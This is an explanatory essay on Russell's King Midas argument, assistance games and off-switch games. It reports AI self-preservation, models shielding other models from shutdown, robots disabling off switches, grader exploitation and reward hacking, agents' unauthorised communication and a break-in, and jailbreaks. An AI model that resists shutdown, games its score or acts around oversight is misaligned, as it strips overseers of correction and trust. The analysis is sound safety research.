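However, the principles affect the model's behaviour through a score. Russell pointed out in his testimony that nothing guarantees a model's rankings are comparable to people's. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the scoring model rates as principled, including some that may only appear so. Training can exploit the scoring model's errors, just as it can exploit terms missing from a designer's formula. Anthropic doesn't assume that the method has worked. In its constitution, the company asks Claude to generally put human oversight above its own ethical views for now, because current models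 may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

Russell was harsher in 2023, when he called constitutional AI and RLHF "highly porous" and said that if they were nuclear containment they would leak continuously and explode frequently. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos that year, he compared training by feedback to saying "Bad Dog" and hoping the dog starts to behave, though he granted that it works to some extent. Training by feedback has since worked better than the comparison suggests, but his complaint was that it comes with no guarantee, and developers still can't give one.

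### Aims learned by imitation

Amodei writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Optimists see this as good news, but Russell, who shares the idea, finds it alarming.

Russell's testimony gives the fullest version of his argument that models may pick up goals from the people they imitate. He describes each goal, such as winning an election or keeping a job as a journalist, as a "mode" of writing, much as a model trained on a mixture of languages learns a separate mode for each. When something in a conversation activates a mode, the model chooses words that serve that mode's goal. The goals can conflict, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

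In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell explained that whether a machine should have human goals depends on the goal. Some are common goals, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change, where everyone is happy whoever does it. Others are what he calls indexical, meaning that they refer to the one who has them. Russell wants to drink his morning coffee, and a robot that had learned to drink coffee itself would be no use to him. People have many indexical goals, and becoming ruler of the universe is one of them. He concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment". A model may properly pursue human goals on behalf of people, but not on its own behalf. His testimony describes the situation as worse than the King Midas problem, because with language models we don't even know what the objectives are.

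Survival is another such goal. According to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026), Russell said at the Delhi summit in November 2026 that systems trained on human data could learn self-preservation and take "pre-emptive" action against people. Bengio made a similar argument on a World Economic Forum podcast. Their argument differs from the coffee argument, in which the robot stays on only to finish its task. A machine that had copied survival as an end in itself would still try to stay on after delivering the coffee, and giving it a better task wouldn't prevent this.

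The evidence for this is fairly thin. Russell's main example is still Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that proposed marriage, and he said on Radio Davos that other explanations were possible. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. A model that has read many such tales may just be continuing one, though whether it is matters less once it can send emails and run programs. The agents in the Hugging Face case gave up their own runs rather readily, which is hard to explain if they had copied a survival instinct.

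Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns learned from human data, perhaps "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If so, the models had learned a decent human value and applied it where people didn't want it, so good values, like bad ones, can make models harder to correct.

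A mode that lasts for one conversation is also much less dangerous than a fixed objective. Microsoft dealt with Sydney by ending every conversation after five prompts and wiping its memory, but that remedy doesn't work for an agent whose job takes days.

### Long tasks, uncheckable work and repeated repair

Safety training remains brittle. Users can get past it with deliberate tricks, known as jailbreaks, and sometimes it fails without any trick. Longer tasks make this worse. If an agent seriously departs from its users' wishes in one action out of 10,000, a task of 100 actions goes cleanly 99% of the time, but a task of 10,000 actions does so only 37% of the time. (This treats the failures as independent. An agent that notices its own mistakes would do better, and one that covers them up would do worse.)

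People also have to be able to tell when something has gone wrong. Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. One proposed answer is scalable oversight, in which weaker but trusted AI systems help people check stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic versions had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. The difficulty of checking also depends on the task. A program can check a formal proof that no person could have found, but there is no quick way to check advice on a policy whose effects take ten years to appear.

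Garriga-Alonso's optimism rests more on the chance to correct models' values than on the values themselves. He argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that new models need enormous amounts of capital and improve rather slowly during training, and that progress has been very smooth.

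Events in the following months supported both sides. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious failure, but it did not permanently weaken anyone's ability to respond, and OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its test results. "I think it's about time", Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But the agents' unauthorised communication had begun two months before the attack, and people can repair only the problems they notice in time. Amodei expects problems to be especially likely once systems become more powerful than people, because the systems can then do many more things, including hide their actions. The damage may therefore not grow smoothly even if ability does. In the budget example, the machine moved money steadily, but most of the loss came at the end.

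Some of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%. Russell agrees that safe AI is possible, but thinks companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Cutting Dalrymple's lower figure of 5% by a factor of a million would give a risk of one in 20 million. Someone could accept every optimistic observation about today's models and still agree with Russell on this.

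### What remains of the King Midas argument

Language models have weakened the part of the argument about giving machines instructions. People still can't state in full what they want, but they no longer have to, because a model can fill in much of what they leave out. If King Midas asked a model to turn everything he touched to gold, it would ask whether he meant to include his food.

The part of the argument about optimising a score holds up much better. Developers still train models to increase a score, and the score still leaves out some of what people want. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dirt may dump it and pick it up again without understanding that its owner wanted a clean floor. A language model can understand both what its users want and what its grader rewards, so it can also recognise where they differ. Better understanding makes a model less likely to misread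 a goal by accident, but better able to exploit a faulty score on purpose.

The argument also holds where people don't know what they want. Russell now calls a machine that knows exactly what people want an unattainable goal, InternetUA reported in October 2026, and he rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. He had explained why in his 2023 talk. Nobody has experienced large parts of the future that powerful machines could bring about, so human behaviour offers no evidence of what people would choose there, and people don't know their own preferences about it either. A model that filled those gaps with confident guesses from old text, and acted on them, would still be a standard-model machine, because it would be pursuing a fixed objective written in English.

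## What does Russell propose to build instead?

Russell wants a machine's objective to refer to what people want without describing it. Suppose Anna sends an assistant to buy whatever is on her shopping list, which the assistant hasn't seen. The task is already definite, and the assistant has good reason to find the list, ask about Anna's handwriting and ring her if the shop has run out of something. A standard-model machine is more like an assistant who has memorised somebody's guess at the list and sees no reason to ring her.

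The three principles of *Human Compatible* turn this idea into a specification. Each of them rules out something that the standard model allows.

### No interests of its own

Under the first principle, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, so its own survival, knowledge, wealth and approval from users cannot be goals in themselves. The machine may still protect itself, but only as far as this benefits people. If it earns a high rating by deceiving its user, it has not given her what she wanted and so has not met its objective.

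Economists study a similar relationship, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who would rather do something else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that a robot, unlike the employee, has no interests of its own to overcome. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave Russell's proposal its mathematical form. It argues that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because engineers who could describe the right reward function could program it into the machine.

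That assumption was natural in 2016 but no longer looks safe. OpenAI's o3 learned during training to side with its grader, although nobody had asked for that. The first principle describes a machine without interests of its own, but it doesn't solve the problem of building one.

### Uncertainty that evidence can reduce

Under the second principle, designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objective. If people can't write down everything they want, a machine that has to pursue what they want can't be sure what that is.

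Uncertainty alone changes less than one might expect, as the earlier budget of 90 units shows. There, the designers forgot the good *c*. Suppose the machine now knows that the true value is √*a* + √*b* + *w*√*c*, but thinks *w* is equally likely to be 0 (*c* is worthless) or 1 (*c* matters as much as the others). If it can learn nothing more, the expected value of any way of dividing the money is

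½(√*a* + √*b*) + ½(√*a* + √*b* + √*c*) = √*a* + √*b* + ½√*c*.

A machine that was certain that *w* = ½ would have the same objective, so the two machines would behave identically. Russell makes the general point in his essay that uncertainty averages out if nothing can resolve it, which leaves a decision problem with a definite objective.

Now let the machine ask someone whether *c* matters before it spends anything.

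| Machine | Spending on *a*, *b*, *c* | Value if *c* matters | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that *c* is worthless | 45, 45, 0 | 13.42 | 13.42 |
| Unsure, cannot ask | 40, 40, 10 | 15.81 | 12.65 |
| Unsure, asks first | 30, 30, 30 or 45, 45, 0 | 16.43 | 13.42 |

The unsure machine that cannot ask hedges, leaving *c* with 10 units. But it would have as much reason as any other standard-model machine to resist an engineer who tried to give *c* more, because that would be a loss under its fixed average objective. The machine that can ask expects an average of 14.92 instead of 14.23, so it should be willing to give up to 0.69 for an answer. A machine certain that *w* = ½ would give up nothing, because no answer could change its belief.

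For this reason, Russell says the two models differ in the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it is running. A machine that is uncertain about those preferences also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is further evidence of what they prefer.

The machine's starting probabilities matter a great deal. If it gives *c* only a 1% chance of mattering and cannot ask, it leaves *c* with less than a hundredth of a unit, and an answer is worth only 0.03 to it. If it gives *c* no chance at all, no answer can help, because Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence) never raises a probability from zero. Russell's essay mentions a proof that a robot of the new kind never leaves people worse off on average, but the proof depends on assumptions about which possibilities the robot considers and how biased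 it is toward some of them.

Designers can still repeat Midas's mistake if they leave out something people value when they list what people *might* want. That omission is easier to avoid than one in a finished objective, because designers can include many possibilities without deciding in advance how much each is worth.

### Preferences read from behaviour

The third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, so programmers cannot type preferences in. People often ask Russell whose values he would put into the machine. In his replies in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he treats putting in values as a mistake and wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer. The magazine had argued that alignment must recognise plural belief systems and worldviews. Russell did not disagree, but thought this was far from impossible to handle.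 He also thought moral dilemmas were a poor guide to the danger, because they have good arguments on both sides and a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without catastrophe, whereas the survival of the human race is not a dilemma.

People can still give such a machine orders. An order is a form of behaviour, so the machine treats it as evidence of what the person wants instead of as an objective. If someone says "Fetch me a coffee", the machine learns that they would like coffee now, at roughly the usual price and trouble, but not that getting it is worth injuring a bystander.

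Past behaviour is also evidence of what people want, as are the traces it has left in the world. In the budget example, somebody was spending 50 of the 90 units on *c* before the machine arrived, which strongly suggests that *c* matters. Citing work by Shah and colleagues, Russell writes that a machine of the new kind will generally be "minimally invasive", avoiding changes to things whose value it doesn't know. Even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will tend to expand what the person can do.

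The technical starting point for this work was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998. It looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. If a commuter walks past a café every morning to reach another one 200 metres further on, the method infers that the second café's coffee is worth at least the extra walk to her. It can't infer how much more the coffee is worth, and many reward functions will fit. Early methods used a rule of thumb to pick one. Later methods assign each a probability and allow for people who don't always choose the best action.

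Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in trying to solve the whole problem by having a machine watch people, work out their reward function and pursue it. One is that the machine would adopt the human reward function as its own, like Russell's coffee-drinking robot. They considered this easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to increase the *human's* reward, and it should use what it learns about coffee only to do that.

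The other flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A sensible person would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under supervision. None of this is an efficient way to make coffee, so a method that assumes efficiency will misinterpret it.

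### The assistance game

To fix both flaws, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the situation as a game with two players who want the same thing. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. The table lists the game's parts alongside the paper's example of a person and a robot making office supplies.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
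|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | The person's stock of paperclips and staples, and whose turn it is |
| *A*ᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
| *A*ᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock for certain |
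| Θ | The possible values of θ, a hidden number or set of numbers that fixes what the human wants | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| *R* | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| *P*₀ | The probabilities of each starting state and θ, known to both players | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later rewards count in full |

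Chance first picks the starting state and θ, and only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both get the same reward, *R*, calculated with the true θ. The robot revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ).

Here P(θ) is what the robot believed about the person's preferences before seeing the action, and P(action | θ) is how likely a person with preferences θ would be to act that way. The second term comes from the robot's model of people, so the robot's inferences are only as good as that model.

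The human teaches and the robot learns without being told to, whenever making the robot better informed would increase the reward they share.

The game also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the robot's strategy can depend on states and actions but not on rewards. The robot therefore has no incoming score to inflate. It would gain nothing by tricking the person into acting pleased, because the payoff depends on what she really wants.

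### Two staples or one of each?

In the office-supplies example, the human acts once and then the robot acts once. Suppose she does what is best for her own turn alone. She makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½.

If the robot sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, because the robot will get no more evidence, it should act as if θ were equal to that average. If the average is *m*, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − *m*) and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples whenever *m* is below 4/9. It therefore makes 90 staples if she makes two staples, 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

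A person who knows this can do better. If she makes two staples, the two turns together are worth

2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).

If she makes one of each, the total value is 1 + 50 = 51. The two plans are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, making two paperclips is better when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values, she should make one of each.

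If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she loses 0.02 by making one of each. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1.

The robot should expect her to do this. When it sees one of each, it now concludes that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554 instead of exactly ½, but its best reply is still 50 of each. Its other replies don't change either, so neither player has a reason to change again.

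Averaged over all values of θ, the two turns are worth 51.5 if the robot learns nothing from her and makes 50 of each. They are worth 69.00 if it learns from a person who ignores it, 69.27 if she teaches, and 69.28 if the robot can read her mind. Teaching adds 0.27, so nearly all the benefit here comes from the robot watching her. The example proves only that acting naturally is not always the best way to teach.

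In a larger test of teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started at a random spot and steered itself. The researchers drew 500 sets of preferences and had the human demonstrate each in two ways. An "expert" demonstration typically went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A teaching demonstration gave up some reward to visit other valuable areas too. The robot did better after teaching on all three of the researchers' measures, including how much reward it lost by not knowing the true preferences.

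The robot also learned best from the teaching human when it expected her to make some mistakes. If it thought she acted at random, it learned nothing from watching her. If it thought she was perfect, many different preferences predicted the same route, and she couldn't show which were hers.

### Planning for both players

Games with private information can lead to an endless regress, in which the robot has beliefs about the human's preferences, the human has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on. Even when the players share a goal, the computation needed to find the best strategies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the game.

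Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is much simpler than that, because θ is the only secret. The game can be planned by an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule to apply privately, such as "if θ is below 0.446, make two staples". This turns the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation, known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

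The coordinator only has to track |*S*| × |Θ| hidden situations, so a game with 10 states and 5 possible values of θ has 50. The players can also play optimally without remembering the game's history. The robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, and the human needs these and θ itself.

The simplification gives the coordinator many rules to choose from. With three possible actions for the human and five values of θ, it must choose among 3⁵ = 243 rules every round, and that number triples with each additional value of θ. Later researchers found more efficient algorithms, but POMDPs are hard to solve in general.

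The proof also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan before she learns θ, and then follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", since nobody can program the human, though they suggest that the results might help to train people as teachers. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of why agreement matters. A person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red to ask for the red object works, but so does pressing red to ask for the blue one, if both players expect it. If they expect different conventions, the robot fetches the wrong object every time, even though both want the same thing and each is acting sensibly. People usually settle on the obvious convention without discussing it, and a robot has to learn to do the same.

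In the office-supplies game, the robot's best replies are the same whether or not it expects the human to teach, so a wrong expectation would have done no harm. Fisac and colleagues built a simulated kitchen where that expectation matters. A human wants soup, but the robot thinks she is making a salad. She can't tell it otherwise, and only the robot can purée the tomatoes. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to choose informative actions reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe sees the same actions but misses the hint.

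Fisac and colleagues then tried four recipes and varied how reliably the human chose good actions. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal.

| How reliably the human chooses good actions | Human ignores what the robot believes | Human teaches and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 24% | 29% |
| Moderately | 38% | 70% |
| Well | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

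Even a perfect cook who ignored what the robot believed got the right meal only 71% of the time, about as often as a moderately reliable cook who taught the robot. But the cooks were simulated, and those that taught did so in exactly the way the robot expected. The results are therefore a good measure of how much a shared understanding helps, but weak evidence of how often real people and robots would have one.

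### Assistance without a finishing line

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their game as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem" and ended by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". In October 2026, Russell told The Information that he regretted the word "alignment", which he said he had first used in 2014, and that he thought perfect alignment was unattainable.

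InternetUA reported that in the same interview, Russell explained why the standard model had seemed to work for so long. People can safely tell a laboratory robot to go to the lift or display a greeting for a visitor, because it can do little else and they can foresee almost everything that might happen. They can't foresee nearly as much when a machine has many more abilities and acts in the wider world.

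Russell thinks nobody can *finish* aligning a machine with human goals, but an assistance game doesn't require anybody to. The machine can be useful while it is still partly ignorant of those goals, as long as it keeps learning and accounts for its ignorance. His position is less gloomy than the headline on The Information's article, which suggested that alignment might be impossible.

The office-supplies game shows what goes wrong when the learning stops. The robot watches the person once and then acts alone on the average of what it has learned, so from then on it is a standard-model machine. Suppose it has seen her make two staples and now makes 90 staples a day. If her drawers fill up with staples and her θ rises to 0.9, each day's staples are worth 9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. A robot that kept watching would see her making paperclips and could switch to making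 them too.

The basic game doesn't allow for this, though, because θ never changes. If a robot had ruled out every θ above 0.446, it could not explain why the same person later made paperclips. The game also assumes that the human knows her own θ, whereas Russell's case against perfect alignment rests partly on people not knowing what they want. Other researchers have extended the game to people who are still discovering their preferences, and Russell lists preferences that change among the open problems.

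Engineers must still give the machine human preferences as its objective, and a sound way of learning about them from behaviour, before it starts learning. If they get either wrong, more evidence may not correct the mistake, because the machine will misinterpret that evidence too. A machine that took "what people want" to mean "what people click on", for example, would become more and more confident in its predictions of clicks. Even so, these two requirements are a much shorter specification than a complete list of human wishes.

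## Would such a machine let people switch it off?

The coffee robot disabled the person who might switch it off, because a shutdown could only lower its score. A robot that is trying to serve her, but is unsure how, has a reason to allow the shutdown, because if she reaches for the switch, she may know something about its plan that it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model to work out when this reason is enough for a robot not to disable its switch.

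The game has one human, one robot and one action that the robot could take on her behalf. The action has a value *U* to her, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a range of possible values and a probability for each. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act straight away, bypassing her, for instance by disabling the switch;
- tell her what it would like to do and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off;
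- switch itself off.

Both players score *U* if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

### Asking Anna first

Suppose Anna's robot has found her a different holiday and could rebook it now. Based on what the robot knows of her tastes, the change is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Rebooking without asking is worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and Anna decides correctly, there is a 60% chance that she allows the change, which would then be worth 30 on average. Otherwise she stops it, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18 on average.

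The robot gains 8 points by leaving the decision to her, because in the other 40% of cases she loses nothing instead of an average of 20 points.

Anna may make mistakes, though. If she chooses wrongly with probability *p*, whatever the holiday is worth, waiting is worth

(1 − *p*) × 18 − *p* × 8 = 18 − 26*p*.

This drops below 10 once *p* passes 8/26, or about 0.31, so a robot that expects her to be wrong a third of the time will act without consulting her.

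The kind of mistake Anna makes also matters. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the error rate to differ between good and bad actions. If Anna's only mistake is approving some bad holidays, waiting is never worse than acting, because a robot that acts without asking goes ahead with all the bad ones. If her only mistake is rejecting good ones, the robot does better to bypass her once she rejects more than 44% of them. So this kind of robot has a reason to bypass people who press the switch too readily, but not people who are too lenient.

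People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by setting the probability that the human allows an action at

π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, Anna wrongly stops a change worth +10 about 27% of the time, but one worth +40 only about 2% of the time. Over the whole range she errs in about 14% of cases, and this costs 1.5 points. Mistakes at the same rate but unrelated to the stakes would cost 3.6.

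### The theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes about *U*, waiting for a rational human to decide is at least as good as acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

A robot that is certain of *U*, as the coffee robot is, learns nothing by asking the human. Waiting for her decision is then only as good as the robot's best alternative if she never errs, and worse if she might.

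The human's choice also has to depend on *U*. The robot would learn nothing about Anna's holiday from a lightning strike on the switch, so if it expected the change to please her, it would have good reason to protect itself from lightning. A robot that treats people's choices the same way, as events with some fixed probability, never has a positive reason to wait for them.

For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve, there is a formula for how much better waiting is than the best alternative:

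Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of *U*, and σ² is the variance of its belief, a measure of how unsure it is. The slope π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as the action gets better, and E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to help or allowing one it expected to harm. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

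The table gives Δ for μ = 10. In the last column, Anna misjudges each action by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15.

| Robot's uncertainty, σ | Anna always right | Anna misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +3.96 | +2.45 |
| 8 | +0.40 | −1.52 |

The fairly confident robot still waits for Anna's decision if she never makes mistakes, though it gains little by waiting. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it acts without consulting her, where the less confident robot would have consulted her.

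### How unsure should the robot be?

Designers shouldn't make robots as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can judge fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful to competent adults. Anna can reject a bad proposal, but she still needs the robot to suggest a good one. If it has 100 holidays to choose from and treats everything it has learned about her as worthless, its proposals will be no better than random, and she will probably have to reject many of them.

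Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells robots to customers with varying tastes. Each robot gets a noisy hint about its customer, and the designer can make it rely on the hint too much or too little. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that gave them a stronger reason to wait but made them less valuable to the customer, especially when they had more actions to choose from. Overconfident robots are hard to correct, but a company that competes on usefulness would notice the value lost to underconfidence first.

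### When the robot has finished learning

Suppose Anna's robot studies her for a year and now believes that the change of holiday is worth between +20 and +60. Acting is now worth +40. If Anna never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is also worth +40, because the robot expects her to say yes every time. If she errs with probability *p*, waiting is worth 40 − 40*p*, which is worse than acting for any *p* above zero. Before the year of study, the robot would still have waited for her at an error rate of 31%.

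Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this the "problem of fully updated deference". A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain will do so only while it remains uncertain. Once it has learned all it can, it behaves like a machine with a fixed objective, and if that objective is wrong, people again face a machine that may resist being switched off.

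Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which presents the argument as MIRI's reply to Russell's centre, describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The machine would welcome an answer from us, but no answer about colours could make it less sure that it should make paperclips.

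The natural reply is that a robot which has learned the truth no longer needs an off switch. If the holiday is worth at least +20 to Anna, pressing the switch would be a mistake, and she loses nothing when the robot ignores her. Ignoring her does harm only if the robot's belief is false, either because its starting assumptions ruled out the truth or because it misread her behaviour. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference reduces to the problem of giving the robot good assumptions to learn from.

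That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection. People want an off switch largely because they doubt they can get those assumptions right, so a switch that works only if they did gives them little protection.

The prospect of learning more can also make a robot less willing to defer. In the original game, the robot can find out about *U* only from Anna's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Suppose *U* again ranges from −40 to +60, and the robot could discover it by reading Anna's old letters, which reduces the payoff by *k*. Reading them is worth 18 − *k*, while asking her is worth 18 − 26*p*. If she errs one time in ten, the robot prefers the letters whenever *k* is less than 2.6. It could leave the switch working while it reads, but Anna might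 then press it by mistake.

Two things slow the fading. Russell expects a machine in the wider world to keep meeting situations that nobody's past behaviour covers, so it would still have questions to ask. And even a robot that knew Anna's preferences perfectly might not know something she does, such as that the hotel has just flooded. This protection depends on people continuing to know relevant things that the machine doesn't, which becomes less likely as machines become more capable.

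### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming mistake can make the theorem's conclusion fail. In its example, a system must choose between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a gamble worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. One system in ten has a plus sign where a minus should be, so it calculates the −50 as +54.

There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and the human is someone the gamble would hurt, which means a loss of 2.5 points on average. Nobody can gain more than 2 points in the other cases, so people would do better without the system, however cleverly they instructed it.

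Giving people a shutdown command doesn't help. As Russell recommends, the faulty system is uncertain which kind of person it serves, but it estimates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, and shutting down is worth 0. The person's command can't change its decision, because its uncertainty doesn't cover the thing it has wrong.

Carey then supposes that engineers wire the system to obey the shutdown command whatever it calculates. The human can now ask for the safe option and shut the system down if it heads for the gamble. This strategy earns her 0.9 on average. But the faulty system still takes the gamble if it can find a way to reach it without ever receiving the command.

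These cases don't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, because it assumes that the robot scores outcomes correctly once it knows the human's type, and Carey's robot doesn't. A defender could make the robot unsure whether its reward function contains a sign error. Carey answers that designers would have to do the same for everything that could matter, and that no computer could reason over so many possibilities. In practice they would use shortcuts, which can also have bugs.

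Carey would therefore like the off switch to depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework, so the proposal adds a second safeguard more than it rejects the first.

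### What does obedience cost?

If people make mistakes, a robot that always obeys them will repeat those mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, measured how much value is lost this way. In their model, a human gives an order at every step, and the robot uses her orders to estimate what she wants, then decides whether to follow the latest one.

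They prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of the human does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, with ten possible actions that differed in ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only if it was the best one. Less rational humans eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but the gains took longer to appear because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

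All this assumes that the robot has been given the features the human might care about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only time and battery charge, and its owner tells it to go the long way round a flower bed. Neither feature could justify the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and drives over the flowers. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, which is the safer error, and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Designers who aren't sure what people care about should therefore give a robot too many features instead of too few.

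Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is probably too short. One order is very little evidence, so a robot that uses a standard estimate (the preferences that make the order most likely) should almost never find a reason to overrule it. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether it would have disobeyed each order if it had considered that order alone. If it often would have, its list is probably missing features, and it goes on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved the results of robots with missing features, and by the end the other robots' results were no worse.

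Carey describes a robot that would pass this check and still do harm. It can't tell a good action from a bad one because its software gives both the same name. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, finishes the trial with a perfect score, and then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether the behaviour of uncertain robots is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. The two papers are closer than this suggests, because Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey in the long term, but think it critical that they "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

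### A machine that knows things you don't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. But a real machine may have more sensors, more memory and more time to think than the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, shows that a difference in knowledge alone can lead a robot to bypass a human who never makes a mistake.

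In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is the old or the new kind, which she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Old code | New code |
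|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant then acts without asking her half the time, even though she is rational and they want the same thing.

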